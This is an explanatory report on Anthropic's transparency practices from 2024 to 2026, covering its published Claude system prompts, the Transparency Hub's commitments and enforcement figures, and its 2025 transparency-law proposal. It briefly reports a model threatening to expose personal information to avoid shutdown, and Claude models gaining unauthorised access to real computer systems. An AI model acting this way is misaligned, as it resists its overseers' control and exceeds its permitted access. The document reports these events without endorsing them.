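# Anthropic's transparency measures and disclosure proposals, 2024 to 2025

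## Publishing Claude's system prompts, from August 2024

Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the American AI company Anthropic in 2021. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then receive further training to answer questions and follow instructions. People use Claude through Anthropic's website and apps, or through other companies' products, which send text to the model and receive its replies through Anthropic's API (application programming interface).

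A system prompt is text that a developer places before every conversation to give a model instructions and information, such as today's date. Users normally don't see it. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, covering its testing, known risks and safeguards. In early 2024 Anthropic still called it a model card. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

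By mid-2024, Anthropic had published model cards for its Claude 3 models and a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023. It had also made voluntary public commitments. Outsiders could learn from these what Anthropic had tested and what it promised to do about dangerous models, but much less about the instructions the chatbot was running on. The exception was a Claude 3 system prompt that Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, posted on X in March 2024 and explained in detail.

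### The log and its first entries

On 26 August 2024 Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, announced that the company would publish its system prompts in a new section of its documentation. The first entries covered Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all dated 12 July 2024. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) that the company had promised to add future changes to the log. According to ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, Anthropic said it wanted to help developers and the public understand how the models work in practice. Alastair Paterson, who runs the data protection firm Harmonic Security, told ITPro that the company probably also wanted to look more open than OpenAI and Google.

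Publishing the prompts would have been an easy way for Anthropic to stand out, because hardly any other company did it. Companies usually treat system prompts as trade secrets, as The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* pointed out, and OpenAI had not disclosed its own. They have a commercial reason for secrecy, because a competitor who reads a system prompt gets a good deal of product design for free. The blogger Drew Breunig, who compared successive Claude prompts in 2025, concluded that most of what a user experiences in a chatbot comes from the system prompt.

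Companies also worry that publishing prompts could weaken security. Vincenzo Ciancaglini of Trend Micro told ITPro that knowing a prompt might help with some kinds of jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), though many techniques work without it. Shaked Reiner of CyberArk Labs thought attackers would get the prompts anyway and that publication mainly helped ordinary users.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt, the longest of the first three, shows how a published prompt can help explain a model's behaviour. Anthropic instructed Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind", never identifying a person from a photo or hinting that it recognised anyone. If the user supplied a name, Claude could talk about that person without confirming that the picture showed them. A user who asks who is in a photo and gets no name cannot tell from the reply whether the model is unable to identify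 the person or forbidden to. The words "as if" strongly suggest a prohibition, and Willison wondered whether the same models might do better with faces through the API, where this prompt does not apply.

On contested topics, Anthropic told Claude to help people express views that many others hold, whatever its own views. Claude was to offer careful information without calling the subject sensitive or claiming to present objective facts. This is an editorial policy, much like a newspaper's, and publishing it lets critics object to its actual wording. The log also lets readers follow the policy over time. *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French-language Anthropic page with the prompt in English, contains the July 2026 prompt for a later model. Under that prompt, Claude is to give the best case that defenders of a position would make and end with opposing perspectives, and it may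 keep its opinions on current political disputes to itself.

The rule on filler words is more trivial but reveals more about how the model behaved. Anthropic told Claude to skip openings such as "Of course!" and "Great!", and specifically banned "Certainly", which implies that Claude had been starting answers with it. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison compared such rules to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did the foolish thing they forbid.

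Breunig found some evidence for this reading. The Claude 3.7 prompt contained step-by-step instructions for counting the letters in a word, a task that language models were known to get wrong. Anthropic dropped the instructions from the Claude 4 prompt, and Claude 4 counted correctly without them. Breunig inferred that Anthropic first uses the prompt to correct a fault, then trains the fault out of the next model. A prompt therefore partly lists a model's current faults, or at least those its maker has noticed and cares about.

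### What a prompt cannot show

An instruction shows what Anthropic wanted, but the model may not follow it. Willison tested this on a small scale with another line removed from the Claude 3.7 prompt, which advised the model on how to spot altered versions of well-known riddles. Claude 4 Sonnet failed an altered riddle without the advice, and still failed with it restored until Willison gave further hints.

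Most of a model's behaviour comes from training, which happens before the model receives any prompt and sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and nobody could read Claude's rules from them anyway. People who read the prompt log in late 2025 also lacked Claude's "constitution", a document describing Claude's values that Anthropic uses in training and released in January 2026. Askell had confirmed shortly before the release that Anthropic trained Claude on the document. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times that of the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

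Safety filters are also separate from the system prompt. Anthropic runs classifiers, which it describes as "separate AI systems", that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from responding. The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders or warnings, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder", that Anthropic may insert into a conversation when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. It includes the purpose of one, a reminder for long conversations, but only the names of the other five. Readers therefore know that Anthropic can add instructions midway through a chat, but not how they are worded.

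In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5 that it would secretly weaken the model's answers to requests about building frontier AI systems. The methods included "prompt modification", according to the passage Willison quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic apologised after AI researchers protested, as Goldman described in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it replaced the hidden measure with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

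Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University, welcomed the 2024 release but told ITPro that people should not overestimate the system prompt's importance. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the prompt does matter for safety. When the company found that the model behind Fable 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and needed improvement in parts of child safety, it largely dealt with both problems by changing the system prompt of its chat product, with a fix in training to follow. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the prompt's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the API without a system prompt. Outsiders who read the published prompts can therefore see a safeguard that API customers do not get unless they write their own.

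### The missing part

The log of system prompts excluded the API from the start, and Anthropic was open about this. Anthropic also left out the descriptions and directions for Claude's tools, an omission that was harder to find. In the apps, these tools let Claude search the web, read files or build small programs in a side window, and the directions for each one often run to pages.

In May 2025, Willison compared the published Claude 4 prompt with a leaked copy of the full text. The directions for web search alone came to 6,471 tokens. They covered matters such as when Claude should search without asking and how many searches to run for a hard question, and they dealt with copyright at length. Claude could quote its sources only once per response, in fewer than fifteen words, and was never to apologise for or admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it.

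That last rule is probably the best argument for publishing the tool text. It governs what Claude concedes about Anthropic's legal exposure, which matters much more to the public than whether Claude uses bullet points. Willison's complaint was milder. He said the tool directions were the best manual available for the product and that Anthropic should publish them officially.

Breunig put the full Claude 4 prompt at about 23,000 tokens, over 11 percent of the model's 200,000-token context window. Search instructions make up more than a quarter of the prompt. Neither writer gave a token count for the published part. The Opus 4.5 prompt of late 2025 was less than a tenth of the constitution's length, so it was probably about 3,500 tokens or fewer. If the published Claude 4 text was a similar size, the log showed roughly a seventh of what the model received. This is a loose estimate, but no plausible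 correction would bring it near half.

The full leaked copy began with the same material that Anthropic had published, so in this case the published log was accurate but incomplete. The leak was of some use as a check because nobody outside the company has a regular way to confirm that the text on the website matches the text in the product.

### The log in 2026

Anthropic has kept up this voluntary log for over two years. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed prompts for five recent models in November 2025, with three logged entries each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The prompts have also become long. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes counted 3,227 words in the prompt for Opus 5.

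Keeping the old versions has proved as useful as publishing the new ones. In September 2026, Breunig argued in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) that changes between versions expose decisions about the product. Willison wrote about the same release in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing lyrics within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it over the use of lyrics in training, and Willison doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

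Willison also keeps an archive with machine-written summaries of each change. According to the summary for Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed rules meant to discourage emotional dependence, such as one against inviting the user to keep talking. The log contains no reasons for changes, so a reader can't tell whether the company thought the rules unnecessary for the new model, moved them elsewhere or changed its mind.

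In April 2026, Willison found that the published prompt still lacked tool descriptions (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026). Claude's chat product had 23 named tools by then, including ones for searching the user's past conversations and looking up places. In September, Willison noticed that rules for ending abusive conversations had disappeared from the published prompt, although Fable 5.1 could still describe such rules when asked. According to the model's output, they came from separate blocks of text that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is not strong evidence, but this one is consistent with the leaked Claude 4 prompt. Willison concluded that "crucial portions" were still unpublished.

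Anthropic has since confirmed the general point in a notice on its *System prompts* documentation page. According to the notice, the company publishes a single version of the core prompt for current models, which applies only to some of the conversations where web search is off. It withholds the versions used in all other conversations, including every conversation where search is on. The notice is undated but was added between 27 October and 29 November 2026.

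Until October, the page described "a system prompt" that gave Claude information at the start of every conversation, so a reader could reasonably assume that the log showed that prompt, minus the tools. Under the new notice, even the core text may differ from the published version in many chats. Anthropic deserves credit for stating this plainly, but it did not say how the versions differ, what share of chats uses the published one, or how long the others have existed. These omissions also make it harder to know how far to trust comparisons between older entries.

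### Other developers

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a public repository of prompts for its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison mentioned it in earlier posts, collected under *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, but wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. That claim is too strong for the whole period, and the April post does not explain why it leaves out xAI.

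The xAI repository did have a serious flaw. In July 2025 Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison could not find the line in the published history. Anyone using the repository to learn what Grok was running on would have studied the wrong text. Willison suspected the manual process by which xAI copied prompts to the site, and recommended an automatic one. No comparable mismatch has come to light in Anthropic's log, where the known problem is omission, but the log also depends on the company to post what it actually uses.

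OpenAI's practice varies by product. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 received hidden text, including at least the current date, even through the API, where developers expect to control the instructions. But OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding tool Codex, including one from 2026 to stop bringing up goblins and raccoons. The French company Mistral also made its prompts public when it released the source code of its coding tool, Vibe, with the prompts in separate readable files. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is closed source, and the log doesn't include its prompt or that of Claude Cowork, the company's tool for office work.

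## The Transparency Hub and the record of voluntary commitments

By the autumn of 2024, Anthropic had joined so many voluntary schemes that few outsiders could have listed its promises. In November the company published them on one web page. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*, an article for the legal news service MLex, that there were 72, all made in the previous 16 months. Anthropic's policy chief called the page an effort to "walk the walk when you talk the talk" and said it could be the start of an industry standard.

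Anthropic made these promises under eight sets of commitments, none of them enforced by law. The best known dates from July 2023, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four other companies agreed with the Biden White House to test their models before release, protect the model weights and report publicly on the models' limitations. The others were the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, two sets of pledges made in Seoul, and narrower pledges on elections, terrorist content, child safety and image-based sexual abuse.

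Anthropic sorted the page by activity. The entry on risk assessment lists nine kinds of testing and review, followed by the names of the commitments they are meant to fulfil. The schemes overlap heavily and are often vaguely worded, so the page is useful at least as a record of how Anthropic interprets them. But the list begins with "we may employ the following techniques", which doesn't establish that Anthropic used any particular technique on any particular model. Readers have to check the system cards for that. The list does include some outside checks, such as tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the company's procedures for managing AI and doesn't certify that Claude is safe.

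At the end of February 2025, Anthropic made the page part of a larger Transparency Hub. A second part of the hub has short summaries of the system cards for people who don't want to read the full documents. The third has enforcement figures, such as the number of accounts banned, and Anthropic dated its first version 27 February. The enforcement figures were the main addition for people who had already read the system cards.

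### The missing White House commitments

About a week after the Hub opened, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from the page. Anthropic had not announced the change. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing text included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. The separate White House pledges on sexual images remained. President Trump had recently revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and several technology companies had been removing language about diversity from their websites, so the deletion could easily look like a political retreat.

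Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on X that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company was "working on a fix". He added that Anthropic continued to follow the commitments. Clark didn't explain in the reply how the text disappeared. It could plausibly have been lost by accident during the move to the new Hub, but outsiders had only Clark's statement to rely on. They learned of the deletion only because somebody had been comparing versions.

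Anthropic did restore the 2023 White House commitments to the page. In the version dated 28 August 2025, they are fourth of the eight items in the closing list. But the restoration seems to have been partial. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version as showing how overlapping White House, G7 and Seoul commitments on risk assessment matched Anthropic's actions. In the August version, the risk assessment entry names only the G7 and Seoul commitments, and no other entry mentions the White House ones. Readers could see that Anthropic still listed the White House commitments, but not which of its activities were meant to fulfil them.

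The July 2026 version likewise never links Anthropic's activities to the 2023 commitments, although it links activities to newer pledges, including the Trusted Tech Alliance and one made in New Delhi. The August 2025 version didn't link activities to the 2023 commitments either, but it included those commitments in its closing list, so the missing links don't show whether Anthropic still lists them.

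The dates on the page are little help in working out what changed when. Anthropic keeps a PDF copy that carries the Hub's name and is dated 19 November 2024. It describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on AI and work that the company launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have changed the text at least ten weeks after the date at the top. The copy also lists the White House commitments, and it may show the page after the repair.

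Still, old copies are worth keeping, because some differences between versions matter more than the disappearance that made the news. In the November 2024 copy, Anthropic stated that by default it did not train its models on anything users submitted, including on the free service. In the July 2026 version, customers "can choose to opt-out of model training", which leaves it to them to object. The description of the election rules also narrowed, from a ban on activities related to political campaigns or elections to a ban on "disruptive and deceptive" ones. Anthropic did notify users in the app about training, but it marks neither change on the Hub.

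### Bans, appeals and reports

Anthropic updates its enforcement figures every six months. The table combines them with the company's separate reports on government requests for user data. Anthropic rounds the numbers of bans, appeals and overturned bans, so the appeal success rates are approximate.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals | Reported to NCMEC | Government requests for data |
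|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 | 0 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 | 22 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 | Not published as of July 2026 |

Account bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, to 11.4 million. Anthropic gives neither the reasons for the bans nor the number of users, so the total is very hard to interpret. If eight times as many people opened accounts, the share of accounts banned hardly changed. A few operators registering accounts automatically could explain millions of bans, and better detection would raise the number even if abuse were falling. Readers also can't tell how many accounts Anthropic banned for serious misuse, such as fraud, and how many because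 they were opened in a country where it doesn't offer Claude.

The apparent doubling of bans between the first and second halves of 2025 may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counts. In August 2025, Anthropic described bans as enforcement of its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, its description also covered breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions. Anthropic didn't say whether earlier totals had included bans for those breaches.

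The number of appeals has mostly followed the number of bans, with 3 to 5 appeals per hundred bans. But a banned user who appealed in the first half of 2026 was about three times as likely to win as one who appealed six months earlier. Perhaps the 2026 bans caught more legitimate users or reviewers became more lenient.

Age checks might also account for some of the 42,000 reversals. According to the July 2026 commitments page, Anthropic disables accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 and restores them if the user proves their age through an outside company, Yoti. The published figures don't show whether Anthropic counts these cases as bans and appeals.

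They also don't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. It reversed about one in 270 of the latest bans, but most banned users never appealed. If the 10.6 percent success rate for appeals held for all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would be mistakes. That is probably far too high, since somebody running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal. The real number could be almost anywhere between the number of bans reversed and 1.2 million.

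A breakdown by reason would help a lot, and Anthropic presumably has most of the information already. It describes what banned users were doing in separate reports on selected cases of misuse, including a cyber espionage campaign in 2025. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires it to report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of its chat product. The Hub links to the first of these reports, which covers May to December 2025. The Hub lists no comparable legal requirement for the half-yearly totals, and Anthropic chooses what goes into them.

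The child-safety figures are somewhat more detailed. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. In mid-2025 it searched only for known images, using "hash matching", which compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with those of images already on file. It has since added a classifier that looks for new material. The classifier accounted for 2,018 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 12,614 from hash matching, so it can't explain most of the increase in reports. More users or wider scanning might explain the rest.

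The last number in the NCMEC column may not be comparable with the others, because Anthropic counted pieces of content until the end of 2025 and switched to counting reports in 2026. The 2026 categories also add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the stated total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy is small, but an outside auditor would have asked about it. NCMEC receives the reports and could contradict a badly wrong figure, but no outside body is able to do this for the bans.

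Government requests for data were rare until late 2025. Anthropic received one in the second half of 2024, for account information, and provided nothing. It reported receiving none in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received two requests for content, such as users' prompts, and provided data in both cases. It also received 20 requests for other account data and provided some data in seven cases. These totals exclude seven requests to preserve data, which did not themselves require disclosure, and any demands under US national security law. Anthropic reports national security demands a year late and only as a range. The range for 2024 was 0 to 99, so there may have been none.

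### How outsiders scored Anthropic

Wang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, two months before the Hub opened. The two agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

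Anthropic met 24 of the 30 indicators, or 80 percent. Only OpenAI did better, with 25, and the companies averaged 53 percent. Anthropic received full marks for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), sharing information with governments and other companies, public reporting, and rewarding outsiders who find flaws. It also received all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images. Claude produced neither, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that many companies met this commitment only because it didn't apply to them. Without those four indicators, Anthropic would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77 percent.

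Anthropic lost points in three areas. On security, the researchers didn't find adequate evidence that the company limited access to model weights to staff who needed it. On research into societal risks, it missed the indicators for empowering its trust and safety team and for advancing privacy. It scored zero on all three indicators for helping with society's greatest challenges, including one that no company met, on helping citizens understand AI.

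A zero meant a lack of public evidence, so Anthropic may have been doing some of this work without publishing enough about it. The Hub has since added a good deal in this area. In the November 2024 copy, Anthropic's examples of public benefit were mostly its customers' work, such as Pfizer's use of Claude in cancer research. By July 2026 it listed Anthropic's own programmes, including a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation and an initial $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers with nonprofits.

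The positive scores need similar caution. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company was also doing something that contradicted it, and they could not see inside the companies. Anthropic's score of 80 percent therefore means that it had published suitable evidence for most of the indicators, which is a weaker claim than that it had kept 80 percent of its promises. Wang and colleagues recommended the company's commitments page as a model for others, but added that this was not a judgment on whether Anthropic met their standard or the White House's.

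The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models, whether or not they promised to. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and appears to be the latest. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Anthropic lost five points and came fourth, behind IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses.

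The researchers had replaced many indicators and made others stricter, so those five points don't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive. It had become less cooperative, though. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that Anthropic prepared its own report in 2024 but left the index team to prepare the initial one in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so Anthropic may have lost some points through lack of effort.

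Anthropic lost many more points on training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, it earned 3 of the first 18 points, which all cover data. It earned them for stating in general terms how it acquires data, identifying its web crawler, and telling users how it trains on their conversations. It withheld other details as proprietary, including the names of its data sources, the amount of data and the mix of languages. For text, an amount rounded to one significant digit, such as 4 trillion tokens, would have met the standard. Anthropic disclosed that it cleaned its data with methods "including deduplication and classification", but the scorers did not award the point, partly because "including" left open what other methods it used.

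Anthropic's main argument against disclosure is that it would help competitors. On licensed data, it added that naming the sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This is reasonable if the only concern is whether Claude is dangerous, but much less persuasive to people whose work went into the model. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Those authors could not have learned from Anthropic's answers to the index what it had used.

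Anthropic disclosed enough to score on all but two of the indicators where its closest rival, OpenAI, scored. The exceptions were data retention and a "bug bounty", a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Wang and colleagues had given Anthropic full marks for its bounties, but the index requires a public programme, and in August 2025 Anthropic still described its programmes on the Hub as private. It had removed the word "private" by July 2026.

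Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI also ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggested that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. The researchers did not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, and thought policymakers should consider whether to intervene.

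## The July 2025 proposal for a transparency law

Anthropic publishes its system prompts and most of the Transparency Hub by choice and could stop at any time. In July 2025 it proposed a law that would require it and its largest competitors to publish some safety documents, mainly safety frameworks and system cards. The proposal did not cover system prompts, account bans or training data.

Congress had just been debating a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Republicans had put into President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported the ban, and it was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

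Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against the ban in the *New York Times* on 5 June. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's newest model had threatened to expose personal information to prevent its shutdown. He wanted Congress to write a federal transparency standard instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he could accept narrow state disclosure rules in the meantime, provided the federal standard later replaced them.

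Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to save a five-year version of the ban with exemptions for some state laws, but the deal collapsed during the voting, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's own amendment to remove the ban (Reuters, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, 2025). States could keep legislating, and there was still no federal standard. Anthropic published its proposal six days after the vote.

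### What companies would have to do

Anthropic explained its reasoning in an announcement, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), and set out the terms in a two-page *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. It offered the terms for federal, state or international use. The two documents differ on a few important points.

Only the largest developers would have to comply. Anthropic suggested identifying them by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples from its internal discussions, it gave thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Under those thresholds, a developer with no revenue could spend $900 million a year on research and still be exempt. Anthropic invited start-ups to comment and said the thresholds should be reviewed periodically.

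Each covered company would need a Secure Development Framework, Anthropic's new name for a safety framework like its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would describe how it assesses and reduces two kinds of "unreasonable" risk: harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials, and misaligned autonomy, where a model causes significant harm by acting on its own against the intentions of its developers and users. Anthropic did not include the risk of people using a model to carry out cyberattacks.

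The two-page document sets seven minimum standards for these frameworks. Most are administrative. For instance, a company would have to name the models its framework covers, put a senior officer in charge of the framework and explain how it can be changed. Companies would have to keep old versions for five years but would only have to publish the current one. To spot changes, outsiders would still need to save their own copies, as they did with the White House commitments on the Hub.

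When it released a new model or added a substantial new capability to an old one, the company would also publish a system card summarising its tests, the results and the safeguards that its framework required. It could redact both the card and the framework. The announcement mentions redactions to protect sensitive information and public safety, but the two-page version also allows a company to remove trade secrets and "confidential business information". The company would have to identify and briefly justify each redaction, but nobody outside it could read the full text to judge whether the justification was fair.

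Companies would have to certify publicly that they were following their frameworks, and lying about it would be illegal. Anthropic presented this ban mainly as a way to protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws generally cover employees who report lawbreaking, and a company that skips a test it voluntarily promised to run hasn't necessarily broken any law. If the company had to certify that it ran the test, an employee who exposed a false certificate would be reporting an offence, and existing protections could apply. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for "material violations", after giving the company 30 days to correct them. Anthropic did not suggest how large the penalties should be.

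### A weak promise kept and a strong one broken

Suppose a company's framework has one employee ask a new model twenty questions about dangerous pathogens and lets the head of product decide whether the answers are acceptable. If the company meets the administrative requirements, publishes the results and truthfully certifies that it followed its framework, it has almost certainly complied with the proposed law, because Anthropic listed what a framework must describe but set no minimum level of testing or safety. An attorney general might argue that twenty questions can't deal with "unreasonable" risk, but neither document defines the word.

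The second company has promised to have outside biologists test its model for two months and not to release it until its safeguards hold up. Then a competitor launches early, and the company releases its model after two weeks of tests. If it still certifies compliance, it has lied, and the proposed law could be enforced against it if someone discovered the lie.

If the company admits what it did, the two documents lead to different results. The announcement requires a certificate that the company couldn't honestly give, but the only offence it describes is lying. The two-page document is stricter because it requires companies to "develop and follow" their frameworks, so an attorney general could act on the breach itself. The company would still have 30 days to correct the breach, perhaps by finishing the tests while the public was already using the model.

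The second company also has an easier option, which is to rewrite its framework before the release to require two weeks of testing instead of two months, and then follow the new version. This would not violate either document as long as the company followed its own procedure for making changes and published the result.

The law would therefore punish some broken promises but not low standards, so cautious lawyers might advise companies to promise less. It would still let anyone read the two frameworks and see that the first company barely tested its model. Giving the public and policymakers a way to tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones was much of what Anthropic said it wanted.

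### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument for such light rules was that evaluation methods become outdated within months, so a law that named particular tests could soon force companies to spend time on useless ones. It also expected agreement on proper standards to take "months to years" and wanted something in place before then. It had already urged speed when responding to a draft report from California Governor Gavin Newsom's AI working group, predicting that powerful AI could arrive as early as the end of 2026.

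This is a good argument against writing specific tests into a statute, but a much weaker one against independent verification. An auditor wouldn't need a fixed list of tests to check whether the second company really tested for two months. An agency could also update detailed standards more easily than a legislature could. When it published a new framework in June 2026, Anthropic itself recommended agency rulemaking to keep guidance current.

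Anthropic also wanted to prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful, and it had reason to worry that they might. *Fight to make frontier AI less secretive*, an article in The Deep View's newsletter from the week of the proposal, reported that OpenAI had recently loosened its safety rules and might release a model it rated "high risk", or even "critical risk", once a rival had released a comparable one. The article also reported that OpenAI had dropped its pre-release tests for manipulation and mass disinformation.

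But OpenAI could have made both changes under Anthropic's proposed law by publishing a revised framework, and manipulation and disinformation were not among the risks a framework had to cover. The law would have required companies to keep publishing a framework, but they could still have changed what it said. Anthropic described the benefit more precisely that December, when it said legislation would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments.

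Finally, Anthropic said that disclosures could give policymakers the evidence to decide whether they needed stronger rules. Amodei expanded on this argument a year later, writing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed legislation could easily have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. The risks were hard to predict even for Anthropic, whose 2025 proposal left out cybersecurity. When Amodei asked for stronger rules in 2026, his leading evidence was what a new model could do in that field.

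### Objections from both sides

People who wanted regulation received the proposal fairly warmly. Eric Gastfriend of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told The Deep View that it was "nice to see a concrete plan coming from industry", since many chief executives ask for regulation and then oppose anything specific. Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) called the plan "very light on detail" but noted that this was deliberate.

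The Deep View itself was less satisfied. It compared self-certified safety frameworks to environmental reports written by oil companies and would have preferred outside auditors, but admitted that it was hard to say who would qualify or could keep up with the technology. This was a real difficulty in 2025, and even in mid-2026 Anthropic wrote that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Still, Anthropic could have asked for a modest start, such as letting a government body read the unredacted documents.

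ARI went further than Gastfriend's comment in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), which argued for binding federal standards for every developer's framework and outside assurance that companies meet them. ARI's president, Brad Carson, pointed out that carmakers, banks and drug companies already work under clear federal rules. ARI did not single out Anthropic's 2025 text, but the company with twenty questions would presumably fail to meet the standards ARI proposed.

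The proposal also doesn't require companies to report incidents. A company publishes a system card when it releases a model, so the card can't cover what goes wrong afterwards. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its 2025 proposal would not have required that report. Amodei has since recalled that Anthropic's position in 2025 was that developers should report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed two months after the proposal, requires this, but the July documents do not.

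Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. The framework must be ready before "deployment" and the system card comes out at deployment, but neither document defines the term. If it means release to customers, as it usually does, a company could use a powerful new model for its own research for months without publishing any test results.

Other critics thought that even rules like these could do harm. Asked about Amodei's call for regulation, Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, told the libertarian magazine Reason that national transparency rules were "absolutely the way to go". But Mittelsteadt warned that no American law would stop bad actors abroad, and that a law could hinder people using AI for defence. This is a stronger objection to rules on what companies may build or release than to a duty to publish test summaries, particularly when companies can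 redact dangerous details.

The cost would also have been small for the companies most clearly covered, since Anthropic said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had frameworks similar to its own. It would have been a greater burden for a company that had just reached $100 million in revenue, and Anthropic's 2026 framework has a revenue threshold of $500 million. Businesses had more reason to worry that the July documents left out Amodei's June suggestion that a federal standard could replace state rules. Companies might therefore have faced both federal and state laws, even though one argument for a federal transparency law, which Reason also reported, was that it would spare them intrusive state rules with audits, liability and even criminal penalties.

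Axios noted on the day of the announcement that the Trump administration was not interested in strict rules, and that mandatory transparency was a "light-touch" approach. Anthropic may have chosen modest terms to suit Washington, but the proposal had not led to a federal law by December 2025, when the company was still asking Congress for the same framework.

### From transparency to outside testing

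Anthropic changed its position in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were unclear, but that "the risks are clearly here" now. The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can fly. Anthropic (2026) stated in its Advanced AI Framework, released with the essay, that "self-assessment is not enough".

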